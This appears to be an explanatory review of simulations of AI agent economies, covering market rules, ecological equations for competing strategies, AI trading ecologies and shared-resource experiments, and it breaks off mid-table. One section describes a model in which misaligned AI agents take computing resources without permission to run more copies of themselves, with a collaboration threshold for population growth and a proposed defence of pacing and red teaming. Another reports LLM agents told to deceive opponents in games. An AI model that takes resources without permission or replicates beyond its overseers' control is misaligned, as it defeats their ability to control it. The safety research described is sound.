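# Ecological and economic simulations of AI agent deployments, and what they imply for institutions

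## What these simulations model and how they are built

Simulations of AI agent deployments are computer experiments in which many software agents trade, compete or share resources in an artificial world while researchers record what happens to the whole population. Economists began to model individual households and firms on computers in the late 1950s. The method has a new use because companies now build AI agents, programs that take a general instruction, plan the steps and carry them out with little supervision. Such agents may come to shop, negotiate and set prices for people and firms. A developer can test one agent by itself, but the effect of thousands of agents on prices or a shared resource depends on how they react to one another. A simulation lets researchers study these effects before they occur in a real market.

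Most of this work uses agent-based models, simulations that specify individual actors and their rules of interaction and then compute what the whole population does. Ecologists call the technique individual-based modelling, and computer scientists speak of multi-agent systems. Axtell and Farmer stress in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* that no equation fixes the aggregate result in advance. Their best-known example is Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, from the 1960s. Red and blue households live on a grid, and a household is content if at least three of its eight neighbours share its colour. Discontented households move to a spot where they would be content. After enough moves, the grid has sorted itself into large single-colour blocks, although no household wanted that. A population-level result that the agents were not instructed to produce is called an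 emergent outcome.

### One round, step by step

Han, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this loop formally in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*. The state of the artificial economy has four parts: public facts such as prices, each agent's private position (such as its cash and stock), each agent's beliefs, and the institution. The institution is the set of rules that fix who may act, in what order, with what information, and how actions become outcomes. Chupilkin (2026) uses a similar definition for simulated markets in *Artificial Institutions*. In each round, agents revise their beliefs based on what they can see, and a decision rule determines each agent's action from its private position, its beliefs and the public facts. The institution then combines these actions into new prices and allocations, which change the agents' private positions. Han and colleagues add a last step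 in which the rules themselves evolve, but they find few systems that include it.

With two sellers and three buyers, the loop is small enough to run by hand. Seller A can supply one unit at a cost of 30, and seller B can supply one at a cost of 45. The buyers each want one unit and value it at 100, 75 and 40. Every participant sees its own cost or value and the public record of earlier rounds. The institution is a posted-offer market, in which sellers post take-it-or-leave-it prices and then all buyers simultaneously pick one seller or pass.

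Suppose A posts 60 and B posts 80. The buyers with values of 100 and 75 both choose A, and the third buyer buys nothing. Since A has only one unit, the institution needs a rule for choosing between the two buyers, such as a random draw after which the loser leaves without buying. If the update rule is that each seller raises its price by 5 after a sale and cuts it by 5 after a round without one, A now asks 65 and B asks 75.

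Surplus measures how well this market did. It is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, summed over the trades made. If the buyer with a value of 100 wins the draw, surplus is 70; if the other buyer wins, it is 45. Two trades would have yielded 100, the most this market can produce. Any single price between 45 and 75 would lead to those two trades, because at that price both sellers want to sell and exactly two buyers want to buy. That price range and those trades form the competitive benchmark, meaning the prices and trades that theory predicts when no participant can influence the price. Researchers use the benchmark to score a market from outside. Chupilkin, for instance, keeps it out of the agents' prompts and applies it only afterwards.

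By the third round both sellers ask 70, well inside the benchmark range, although neither seller's rule includes that range. Surplus still reaches 100 only if the two buyers happen to choose different sellers. Changing one rule of the institution, so that the loser of the draw can turn to the other seller, can raise surplus with the same agents, costs and values. In the first round, if the buyer with a value of 75 wins A's unit, the buyer with a value of 100 pays B's price of 80, and surplus rises from 45 to 100.

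Larger simulations add more components to the same loop. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) places 100 agents in a model of the Lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses at their real locations. Simulated time advances in one-hour pulses, but the agents wake and act at different moments within each pulse, so they do not all decide at once. Each agent has a memory and 19 permitted actions, including buying food, starting a shift, setting a price and paying another agent. A ledger accounts for every rupee. Money enters only through tourists and a government account, so the researchers can follow a sum through the town and see where it stops.

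### Three kinds of agent

The loop does not depend on what sits inside the agents. What the modeller has to assume does.

Sellers A and B follow a fixed rule. Many published models use equally simple rules, such as Axtell and Farmer's example of a firm that lowers its prices by 5% whenever inventory exceeds a target. In these models, the modeller assumes the behaviour itself, so any reader can see the assumption and dispute it. If real sellers behave differently, the result does not describe them.

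A Q-learning agent is a program that uses trial and error to build a table of how much each action is worth in each situation. If seller A chooses among twelve prices (45, 50 and so on up to 100), and the situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers posted last time, the table has 144 rows and 12 columns. After each round, the program moves one of the 1,728 entries towards the profit just earned plus the estimated worth of the situation that follows. The modeller sets the available prices, which facts count as the situation, how heavily new experience weighs against old, how much later profit matters, and how often the agent tries a price at random, but doesn't write the pricing rule itself. These settings can drive the result. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites work suggesting that learning programs arrive at prices above the competitive benchmark because they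 explore too little.

An LLM agent makes its decisions by sending a text prompt to a large language model and acting on the answer. Seller A's prompt would state its cost, explain that it earns price minus cost if it sells, and list the earlier rounds. The modeller chooses the model, the wording, the memory and the permitted actions, but doesn't write a decision rule. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) contrasts this with traditional simulation, where researchers specify the rules, and points to planning, use of memory and social interaction that would be hard to write down in advance.

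Anyone could inspect the assumption an explicit decision rule makes about how agents behave. A language model also contains a decision rule of some sort, but it lies in hundreds of billions of parameters, beneath the developer's fine-tuning, filters and hidden instructions, where nobody can read it. Even if the agents do optimise something, Hadfield and Koh write, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". The choice of model therefore becomes an assumption in its own right. When Regmi and colleagues replaced the language model behind their simulated town, every outcome they measured changed, whereas deleting the agents' memories changed none of them detectably.

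### Stand-ins for people, and AI agents as themselves

Researchers put language models into artificial economies for two different purposes, and a run can serve one of them while failing the other.

One purpose of these simulations is to learn about people. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) propose treating a language model as a rough computational model of a human, which they call *Homo silicus*. In one experiment they gave GPT-4 political personas from socialist to libertarian and asked whether a hardware store acts fairly when it raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. In the original 1986 survey, about 82% of respondents called a rise from $15 to $20 unfair or very unfair. The left-leaning personas also judged it unfair, the right-leaning ones were more tolerant, and bigger rises generally drew harsher judgements. Work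 of this kind is judged against human behaviour, and Horton and colleagues accept that results still need confirmation with real people. They also worry that a model may have memorised the famous studies. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) adds that language models tend to capture only a narrow, typical part of human variation, and that outcomes can shift with the wording of the prompt.

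The other purpose is to learn about AI agents. Lee, Bu and colleagues argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) that AI agent populations deserve study in their own right, not as imitations of human society. A simulation built for this purpose can run the same software that a company deploys, whereas a simulation of people can only approximate them. Hadfield and Koh note that experimenters can also give AI agents the same stakes as in a real deployment, so laboratory findings might carry over to the real world better than findings from human subjects do.

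A result from the Pokhara town shows how much a simulation's purpose matters. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. After 311 simulated hours, the recipients still held 96.7% of the money. Two separate estimates put the share they spent at 3% to 4%, neither distinguishable from zero. Human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. The simulation therefore fails to represent how the people of Pokhara spend, but it provides useful evidence of how these agents handle money for anyone who plans to give them household budgets. This evidence covers only the configuration that Regmi and colleagues ran, and agents with a different model, prompt or set of tools might spend more freely.

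Hadfield and Koh give another reason not to simply relabel the humans in existing economic models as AI agents: small differences in individual behaviour can grow large once many agents respond to one another. Researchers have not settled how large a population must be before such effects appear. Lee and colleagues reserve the word "society" for a large population of autonomous agents with their own objectives that live under shared rules and interact over a sustained period. In their view, no existing system meets that standard, and they note that market experiments often have only two agents.

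### Ecological and economic models

Ecological models follow populations of agents or strategies that grow, compete and share resources. They mainly track the number or share of agents of each type, and whether successful types become more common. Economic models usually hold the population fixed and follow prices, trades and welfare under given rules. The two-seller market is an economic model. If a profitable seller could open a second stall and a losing one had to close, the market would also be an ecological model, and the interesting question would be which pricing rule remains after a hundred rounds.

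The ecological question matters in practice because an operator can copy a successful software agent far faster than a firm can train a worker. Ely and Szentes (2023) combine the two views in a mathematical model, which an earlier version of Hadfield and Koh's chapter summarises. In the model, machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some mutant machines multiply faster than the rest, and buyers cannot perfectly tell them from sound ones, so market prices misallocate resources. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. This is a theorem about a stylised economy, not a forecast, but a model that tracked only prices or only population numbers would not capture the mechanism.

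### Sealed and open economies, and their rules

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies economies of AI agents by origin and permeability. An agent economy is intentional if somebody built it for a purpose, such as safe experimentation, and emergent if it arose as a by-product of widespread adoption. ("Emergent" here describes how the economy arose, not the emergent outcomes inside it.) Permeability is the extent to which the agent economy and the human economy affect each other.

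Tomašev and colleagues expect that, without intervention, the agent economy will drift towards being both emergent and highly permeable. At the extreme, a fully permeable agent economy is just AI agents taking part in the existing economy. They regard permeability as the variable that policy can change, for example by giving agents their own currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money. No single firm or authority sets permeability, so sealing off an agent economy even partly requires many parties to act together. Sealing it completely would be pointless, because nothing that happened inside would be useful to anyone outside.

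Nearly every simulation is deliberately built and sealed off from the real economy, unlike that default path. Researchers designed the Pokhara town, for example, and its rupees buy nothing outside it. A crash there ends when the program stops. Applying a simulated result to a real deployment therefore means extrapolating from such an economy to one that nobody designed and that people, firms and their money move in and out of.

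The rules for such an open economy are still largely unwritten. Existing markets rest on property, contract and company law, all of which lawmakers wrote for humans, and Hadfield and Koh list what would have to be settled for AI agents:

- *Identity and liability.* Should every agent that signs a contract be registered to a person or company that answers for all it does? The law seldom holds people liable for acts they could not foresee, and an instruction such as "go make $1 million" leaves a great deal unforeseen. The alternative is legal personhood on the model of the corporation, but then agents would need assets of their own for a court to seize.
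- *Records.* How long should a broken contract count against an agent? Lasting records let others punish bad conduct, yet they can also drive all custom to a few agents with long histories, and agents might falsify them.
- *Licensing.* Should agents need approved training before they work in law, finance or critical infrastructure, or be confined to approved platforms? Who should do the approving, and are some agents too dangerous to admit at all?
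- *The boundary of the firm.* A regulator can judge a car by testing the finished product. Judging an advanced AI model also takes access to its data and training procedures, which companies now treat as trade secrets.

A modeller can add several of these to an artificial market as institutions and compare the outcomes. A few lines of code can make records expire after ten rounds or limit a platform to licensed agents. The method is poorly suited to trade secrecy, because the difficulty there concerns what an authority may inspect rather than how agents behave once they trade.

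### What a run can establish

Axtell and Farmer describe each run of an agent-based model as a "sufficiency theorem". The run shows that certain starting states and behaviours are enough to bring the agents to a definite new state after a given number of interactions. Because one run shows this only for its own starting values and random draws, researchers vary both over many runs to learn under which conditions the outcome does and does not appear.

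Axtell and Farmer print Schelling's segregated grid beside a census map of Buffalo, New York, and the two look alike. The likeness shows that mild preferences could have been enough to produce a pattern of that sort, but not that they produced Buffalo's, since discrimination or differences in income might have led to a similar one.

The share of runs that produce an outcome doesn't measure how often that outcome occurs in the world. If sellers end up above the competitive benchmark in 70 runs out of 100, that 70% depends on the costs, rules and starting prices the modeller chose, and another modeller's choices might give 10%. Turning it into a real-world frequency requires data on how common those conditions are in actual markets. Axtell and Farmer say that models with that kind of grounding, in which agents' behaviour is set from data on individuals, are still in their infancy. A modeller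 who runs the deployed software itself doesn't have to guess how the agents behave, but still has to find out which other agents they will meet, under what rules, and with how much money.

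## Ecological equations for competing strategies and growing populations of agents

The mix of agents in a market changes as operators copy agents that earn well and retire those that lose money. Biologists describe similar processes with two families of equations, which economists and AI researchers have borrowed. The replicator equation tracks the shares of competing strategies within a population, and the Lotka-Volterra equations track the sizes of populations that help or harm one another.

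### The replicator equation

Under the replicator equation, a strategy's share of the population grows when the strategy earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less:

dx_i/dt = x_i × (π_i − π̄)

Here x_i is the share of agents using strategy i, π_i is what they earn, and π̄ is average earnings across the population. The share appears on the right-hand side because strategies spread by copying, and a strategy with more users offers more examples to copy.

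Suppose strategy A earns 2 − 3x when its share is x, while strategy B always earns 0.5. A might be a program that exploits a pricing mistake. Its first users do well, and each further user leaves less for the others. With only two strategies the equation becomes

dx/dt = x × (1 − x) × (1.5 − 3x)

When 20% of agents use A, A earns 1.4, compared with a population average of 0.68, and its share rises at a rate of 0.144 per unit of time. When 80% use it, it earns −0.4 and its share falls at the same rate. At 50%, both strategies earn 0.5 and the shares stop changing. Any population that starts with users of both strategies moves to this even split. A's earnings show density dependence, meaning that a strategy's success depends on each strategy's share of the population or of its wealth.

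A benefits nobody in the long run, because everyone earns 0.5 at the resting point, the same as if A had never existed. Average earnings would peak at about 0.69 with A at 25% of the population, but A still earns 1.25 there against B's 0.5, so agents keep switching to it. Under this kind of selection, a strategy spreads when it earns more than the current average, which may not leave the population best off.

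The equation cannot introduce new strategies, because a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, however profitable it would be. It also tracks only shares, so it doesn't show any change when a population doubles in size with the same mix.

### Lotka-Volterra interaction terms

The Lotka-Volterra equations deal in absolute numbers:

dN_i/dt = N_i × (r_i + Σ_j a_ij N_j)

N_i is the size of population i, and r_i is the rate at which it would grow or shrink if every population were tiny. The interaction term a_ij is the effect of each member of population j on the growth rate of population i. The term a_ii is usually negative and represents crowding. For two different populations, the signs of a_ij and a_ji describe the relationship. The populations compete if each lowers the other's growth, and they are predator and prey if one gains while the other loses. If both gain, biologists call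 the relationship mutualism or symbiosis.

A predator-prey pair can behave very differently from the replicator example. Suppose the prey's growth rate is 1 minus 0.1 per predator, and the predators' growth rate is 0.05 per prey animal minus 0.5. With ten of each, both populations stay constant. With ten prey and five predators, the prey multiply. The extra prey feed more predators, which eventually eat the prey back below ten and then starve. The two populations keep cycling around ten of each and never settle there.

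### Trading strategies as species

*Market force, ecology, and evolution* (Farmer, 1998) applies these equations to finance, treating a trading strategy as a species and the capital invested in it as its population. A profitable strategy grows because its users reinvest their gains and attract more money from outside investors.

The link between one strategy and another is the price. In Farmer's model, traders send their orders to a market maker, a dealer who absorbs any excess of buying or selling and moves the price by a set formula:

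change in log price = net order / λ

The constant λ stands for liquidity. If it is 1,000,000, a net purchase of 10,000 raises the price by about 1%, no matter who buys. Economists call such a formula a price-impact function. Farmer derives this one from the single requirement that two orders in a row move the price exactly as far as one order of their combined size.

Under this formula, a strategy's average profit is the sum of contributions from each of the other strategies, plus whatever it earns from dividends and outside news. A strategy gains from another to the extent that it takes the same positions one step earlier, and loses to the extent that it holds the same positions at the same time. Farmer collects these contributions in a gain matrix, and the signs of its entries show which strategies compete, which prey on others and which support each other. When profits are reinvested slowly,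 each strategy's capital follows the Lotka-Volterra equations, with the entries of the gain matrix as the interaction terms.

In this model, a strategy's effect on itself is never positive, because its buying raises the price it pays and its selling lowers the price it receives. Two funds with the same strategy therefore always reduce each other's profits. This holds even for trend followers, who buy after the price has risen, although many traders believe they gain when others follow the same trend rule. A strategy's total profit rises and then falls as more capital is invested in it, so each strategy has something like a carrying capacity.

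Farmer also considers how far traders will exploit a predictable price pattern. A trader who blindly reinvests in the pattern ends up eliminating it, along with the profit. A single trader who understands the effect of their own orders stops earlier, at the point of maximum profit, and leaves half the pattern in place. The market is therefore less efficient with one trader of this second kind than with many of them, or with one who reinvests blindly.

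### Why the price rule matters

*How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) keeps the analogy but replaces the price-impact function with market clearing. At each step, the program searches for the price at which total demand for the stock equals the fixed supply.

How far an order moves the price depends on the wealth of the traders who can take the other side. Suppose someone sells 100 shares, and value investors buy 50 more shares for each unit the price falls. The price has to fall by 2. If those investors had a fifth of the wealth and bought only 10 more shares per unit, it would have to fall by 10. A price-impact function with a constant λ gives the same fall in both cases. Wealth still affects profits in Farmer's equations, because a larger fund places larger orders, but the interaction terms stay roughly constant as capital moves between strategies.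 Scholl and colleagues regard the price-impact function as a linear approximation to market clearing that is accurate only near one division of wealth. A model that uses it therefore leaves out much of the density dependence.

Their artificial market has one stock, one bond that pays 1% a year, and three funds, each representing all investors of its kind. Value investors buy when the stock costs less than their estimate of its future dividends. Trend followers extrapolate the latest price movement. Noise traders trade largely at random, with a slight bias towards the stock's value. To map the density dependence, the researchers first held each fund's wealth constant and tried many divisions of wealth among the three.

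Value investors and trend followers both earned less as their own wealth grew, and each of the three strategies did best in the region where it was small. All three earned the same return, about 2.05% a year, at a point near the centre of the map. Investors could not distinguish this from the 2% they could earn by simply holding the stock. Around this point, every strategy gained when either of the others grew. This makes sense because a strategy that grows too large leaves mispriced stock for the others to exploit, although the result at first surprised Scholl and colleagues.

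The relationships between strategies changed sign depending on how wealth was divided. Near the resting point, an increase of one percentage point in the trend followers' share of wealth raised the value investors' return by an estimated 0.22 points or so. Where value investors held 55% of all wealth, the same increase slightly lowered their return, while trend followers still gained from them, so a mutually beneficial relationship had become one of predator and prey. Interaction terms that change in this way don't fit the simple Lotka-Volterra equations, which Scholl and colleagues judge a poor approximation for their market. Whether real financial markets ever cycle like predators and prey remains an open question.

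When trend followers held much of the wealth, prices became unstable and no strategy dominated. When they held 80%, value investors profited from noise traders, trend followers from value investors, and noise traders from trend followers. Scholl and colleagues don't consider this region realistic, except perhaps in rare extreme conditions. But once the funds could reinvest, chance gains and losses often pushed the division of wealth more than 20% from its resting point, sometimes far enough to make prices highly volatile even outside that region. In one run of 200 simulated years, the three funds' wealth accounted for 79% of the variation in volatility and 33% of the variation in mispricing. The worst episodes came when value investors suddenly lost wealth while trend followers were rich.

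The market returned to its resting point very slowly because skill is hard to tell from luck. The researchers estimate that an investor needs roughly 400 years of returns to confirm that a strategy offers 20% more return for its risk than a stock index. Varying how strongly investors responded to profits, from a tenth of the default rate to three times the default, hardly changed the speed of adjustment. This suggests that operators' ability to copy software in seconds would not by itself make a market settle sooner, but would move money faster towards strategies that may only have been lucky.

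The three strategies coexist partly because Scholl and colleagues chose parameters that gave each one some region where it was profitable. They also let value investors borrow far more heavily than investors using the other two strategies. They have no equivalent map of a real market, because that would require records of who traded with whom, which few researchers can obtain. Regulators may be able to obtain them, and the paper suggests that they track the wealth behind each strategy as an early sign of instability.

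### A market of mixed AI traders

Scholl and colleagues leave open what happens when new strategies keep arriving. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinEvo*, add that process to a market with 20 types of trader. Some follow fixed rules, some use neural networks that forecast prices, some learn by trial and error, and some are LLM agents that read the news, built on the model GPT-4o-mini. In simplified form, the share x of each type changes at every step by

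s × x × (V − V̄) + u × (m − x) + noise

The first term, selection, is the replicator equation with strength s, but it uses V, a smoothed estimate of each strategy's long-run value, instead of the strategy's latest profit. The second term, innovation, represents experimentation and social influence, and pulls the shares towards a randomly drawn mix m at rate u. The noise term represents outside shocks and scales with the strategy's own share. Selection and noise are therefore both zero for a strategy that has died out, and only innovation can bring it back.

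Zou and colleagues ran the market 128 times per setting and then removed one term at a time:

| Version | Average share of the largest strategy | Changes in the dominant group of strategies |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 34% | 4 |
| Without selection | 7% | 14 |
| Without innovation | 53% | 1 |
| Without noise | 38% | 3 |

They conclude that selection brings efficiency, innovation preserves diversity, and noise keeps the market from locking in too early. Much of this follows from the equation. A term that pulls shares towards a mixed population will preserve diversity in any market, and without selection the shares drift close to the even split of 5% each. The table shows that the program behaves as designed and how large each effect is at the chosen strengths. Measuring how strong selection and innovation are among real traders would require estimating s and u from data.

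The more informative results show how much a strategy's success depended on its surroundings. The market became more diverse after an artificial piece of very good news, but LLM agents came to dominate it after very bad news. These agents also ranked well over longer simulated periods of rising and falling prices. Yet in a one-day simulation of 7 July 2025, based on real news, two of the LLM agents that had dominated after the bad news each lost more than two thirds of their money, while two neural-network forecasters made large profits. Testing each trader against recorded prices would not have revealed these reversals, because recorded prices don't react to the traders.

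It is unclear how closely the simulation resembles real trading. On that day, 15 of the 18 listed trader types lost money, and seven lost more than 80%. As evidence of realism, Zou and colleagues point to the market's returns, which show the frequent extreme movements of real prices more clearly than those of two rival simulators. But a simulated market can reproduce that pattern even if its traders lose money at an implausible rate.

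### Substitutes and complements for human skill

The replicator equation applies wherever people copy what seems to work, with or without a market. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study how people will come to use generative AI in creative work. The competing strategies are human habits rather than AI agents. Some people let the AI produce most of the work, as a substitute for their own skill. Others use it as a complement, asking for suggestions but still doing the work themselves. A third group doesn't use AI at all.

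In the model, everyone in each generation tries to learn from the most skilled person they can find. Most learners fall somewhat short, but results vary enough that a few surpass the person they copied, which gives the next generation someone better to learn from. AI reduces how far learners fall short and makes their results more alike. In the main comparison, complementary use of AI reduces the typical shortfall by 20% and the spread of results by 5%, while substitution halves both.

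Substitution wins the competition between individuals because its users end up more skilled on average, so others copy them. This holds as long as the typical shortfall is not small compared with the spread. When Zhong and colleagues put the simulated skill levels into the replicator equation, substitution displaced both alternatives whatever the starting mix of the three.

However, long-run progress depends more on the best result than on the average. With the model's distribution, the best of 1,000 learners typically lands about 7.5 times the spread parameter above the most common result, so halving the spread removes much of the next generation's head start. A population that adopted substitution was ahead at first, but one that adopted complementary use overtook it after 18 generations. As with strategy A, substitution spreads even though the alternative serves the population better in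 the long run.

Group selection can reverse the outcome. Zhong and colleagues simulated 1,000 people in three groups, one with some early complement users, one with some early substitute users and one with neither. People met someone from their own group in 85% of encounters and could meet anyone in the rest. Substitution spread too slowly to reach the complement group before that group's greater variety made its members visibly more skilled. The other groups then copied them, and complementary use took over. In the same simulation without groups, substitution won.

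That result comes from a single run. In a series of 100 runs with other parameters, complementary use prevailed only when more than 90% of learning stayed within the group, so the boundaries have to be strong. Firms and professions seem unlikely to keep a convenient way of using AI to themselves to that extent. Zhong and colleagues nonetheless recommend preserving organisational boundaries and a diversity of AI models. They acknowledge that they lack strong quantitative evidence for their model's account of how culture accumulates and how AI affects learning.

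### Selection among programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, apply the replicator equation to payoffs they measured between LLM agents. In an open-source game, each player submits a program instead of a move, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. The researchers had the LLM Kimi-K2 write programs under three instructions: maximise your payoff, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or maximise it using deception where that helps. Over ten rounds, each agent could study its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own.

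They used two games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coloured coins. A player earns 1 point for taking a coin of their own colour, and if a player takes the opponent's coin, the opponent loses 2.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner played every type of agent against every other and put the average payoffs into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over from any mixed starting population. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of either all cooperators or all deceivers was stable. Which one emerges depends on the initial mix, so an institution that sets the starting population, such as a platform that admits only certain agents, could in principle decide the long-run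 result. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation survives in the prisoner's dilemma because simple programs that reciprocate cooperation work well there, whereas the Coin Game requires spatial planning that is harder to write into a program.

The researchers measured nine average payoffs per game, with ten runs for each pairing, and used the equation to extrapolate from them, so no population of agents actually evolved in this test. A population of deceivers is stable if deceivers earn more against one another than a newcomer would earn against them, but with so few runs, a small difference could be due to chance. The payoffs are also fixed, while agents that can rewrite their code might find new responses as the population changes.

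### When the number of agents grows

These models all concern which strategy becomes more common. Ecologists also study whether a population grows at all, and *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) applies this question to misaligned AI agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. In the model, these agents try to obtain more computing resources without permission and use them to run more agents. The population loses members when budgets run out or defenders shut agents down.

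Time passes in intervals, each as long as an average attempt to add agents. Without collaboration, each of the N agents makes its own attempt and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ agents on average, and a fraction μ of the population disappears in each interval. The expected gain is κqN and the expected loss is μN, so the population changes by

N × (κq − μ)

per interval. N multiplies both gains and losses and has no influence on which is larger. The population grows if q exceeds μ/κ and shrinks if it does not. With κ = 1, μ = 0.2 and q = 0.1, the expected decline is 10% per interval for ten agents and for ten thousand. There is no critical population size, only a critical level of individual ability.

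With collaboration, all N agents work on one joint attempt, and a larger group is more likely to succeed. Crawley and Tanaka derive the probability of success from a picture of the task as a branching search through possible sequences of steps. Searching one step deeper resolves a constant fraction of the remaining failures, but it multiplies the work required. If the work a group can do is proportional to its size, the probability of success is

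p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate observed in a reference group of N_ref agents. The exponent β, called the collaboration gain, measures how much adding agents helps. Each doubling of the group multiplies the probability of failure by 2^(−β).

A successful joint attempt adds κ agents for every existing one, so the expected change per interval is now N × (κp(N) − μ). Gains and losses balance when p(N) equals μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit. Setting the formula for p(N) equal to p_crit and solving for N gives the critical population:

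N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

Their main example starts from a laboratory that has tested 16 agents together and found a success rate of 0.10. The critical rate is 0.20 and β is 0.035. The probability of failure has to fall from 0.90 to 0.80, a ratio of 1.125. Raising 1.125 to the power 1/0.035 gives about 28.9, and multiplying by 16 gives a critical population of about 463. Since each doubling removes only about 2.4% of the remaining failures, this takes almost five doublings. The table shows the result when κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, one pair of values that fits the example:

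| Agents | Chance of joint success | Expected change per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −10.0% |
| 100 | 15.6% | −4.4% |
| 463 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +2.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +8.2% |

The agents are equally capable in every row. Ecologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect: a population below a certain size shrinks, and one above it grows, because members help one another. It is named after Warder Clyde Allee, who reported with Edith Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. Any small departure from the threshold of 463 tends to grow, unlike in the replicator example, where the population drifted back to 50% from either side.

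These are expected values, and actual outcomes can differ widely because a single success doubles the population when κ is 1. A group of 300 agents has about a 19% chance of success per interval, and one success would take it well past the threshold of 463. A population below the threshold will probably die out, but lucky successes can still make it grow.

### What the threshold rests on

Crawley and Tanaka state their assumptions explicitly:

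- The mix of models, tools and budgets stays the same as the population grows.
- A successful attempt adds agents in proportion to the number already present, and computing resources never become scarce.
- The fraction of agents lost is constant, so a large population is no easier to detect than a small one.
- Each further step of search resolves the same fraction of the remaining failures, while the work required grows exponentially with depth.
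- Useful work rises in proportion to the number of agents, with no bottleneck in communication or in checking results.
- A success adds more agents per member than an interval removes (κ is greater than μ). Otherwise even certain success could not produce growth.

Several of these assumptions favour growth. If defenders notice large groups sooner, or if computing resources run short, the expected change in the lower rows of the table could turn negative again. The paper's appendix shows that other assumptions about collaboration move the threshold or remove it. The outcome is also very sensitive to β, as the recalculated thresholds in the section on modelling assumptions show.

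There is little evidence on β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to results that OpenAI published for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a software-security benchmark, the fitted values ranged from 0.025 to 0.069 depending on how much reasoning the agents did, a range that includes the example's 0.035. On a web-search benchmark, they ranged from 0.11 to 0.33. Each fit uses only three points, and neither benchmark measures whether agents can increase their own number. Many other curves would pass through the same points but give different values at 500 agents, so Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a consistency check.

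Crawley and Tanaka's model shows that a small group of agents can test as safe even though a larger group of the same agents would grow, if collaboration raises the success rate far enough and the other assumptions roughly hold. They call the model a "toy theory" and say that it isn't meant to make precise quantitative predictions. It doesn't establish that any existing population of agents is near a threshold, and 463 is an illustration, not an estimate.

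### Population pacing

Crawley and Tanaka therefore propose what they call population pacing. A developer would gradually increase the number of agents working together in a controlled environment, measuring at each stage how the success rate changes with group size. It would use these measurements to estimate the critical population and keep deployments below it. Each new generation of models would need a new estimate, because the critical population is lower for more capable agents. Crawley and Tanaka call the testing ecological red teaming, by analogy with red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for ways a system can do harm.

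The proposal addresses a gap between testing and use. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results for groups of agents on security-related tasks stop at 16. The tasks differ, and the larger run does not show whether its agents could have multiplied. Still, a test of 16 agents is not enough to predict how 10,000 will behave when they collaborate.

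Measuring larger groups would be worthwhile even if the formula for N_crit is wrong, since it would show whether success levels off or keeps rising. Turning the measurements into a safe limit is harder because the limit also depends on how quickly defenders shut down unauthorised agents (μ) and how many more agents the acquired resources can support (κ). A developer can control both in a test environment but would have to estimate them for the outside world, where they may change after deployment.

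## Experiments with AI agents that share scarce resources

Crawley and Tanaka's model assumes that computing resources never run short. When a resource is scarce, each agent's share depends on how much the others take. Researchers have built small simulated worlds to see how AI agents cope with this.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a forerunner of this work. In one version, five LLM agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes. Each month they choose how much to catch, and they talk to one another. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, so a full lake recovers if each agent takes 10 tonnes. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, the fishery collapses. Only the most capable models sustained the stock, and even the best lasted the full year in fewer than 54% of runs. Letting the agents talk helped, as did prompting them to consider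 what would happen if everyone took the same amount. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these survival rates are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

### Requests for a resource of unknown capacity

Agents in GovSim can talk and see how much of the shared resource is left. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies agents that can do neither, such as medical devices that share a hospital's wireless channel or electric cars that compete for charging points. In each round, seven agents independently decide whether to use a resource or hold back. They know neither its capacity C nor how many agents there are. If more than C agents try to use the resource, it overloads, and the agents that held back score +1 while the others score −1. If C or fewer try, the scores are reversed.

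Each agent contains a small language model, such as GPT-2 from 2019. The model reads how many agents tried in recent rounds, for example "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next number. An outside program that does know C adds up the probabilities of all the numbers from 0 to C. The result, f, is the forecast chance that demand will stay within capacity. The agent then tries to use the resource with probability

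p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

where p is the agent's disposition. Suppose f is 0.2. An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast and tries 20% of the time, while an agent with p = 0 bets against it and tries 80% of the time.

Johnson switched four variables on and off or varied them:

- *Nature:* the agents use either the same language model or a mixture of six.
- *Nurture:* p either stays fixed or changes through a simple form of trial-and-error learning.
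- *Culture:* agents may sense one another's dispositions and form groups with similar agents, which Johnson calls tribes.
- *Scarcity:* capacity ranges from 1 to 6.

The first three variables give five populations. Johnson calculated the results for the first two populations and simulated the other three, with 20 runs of 500 rounds at each capacity.

| Population | Models | Learning | Groups | Overload when capacity is very scarce |
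|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flippers | Identical | No | No | Lowest |
| Identical learners | Identical | Yes | No | Highest |
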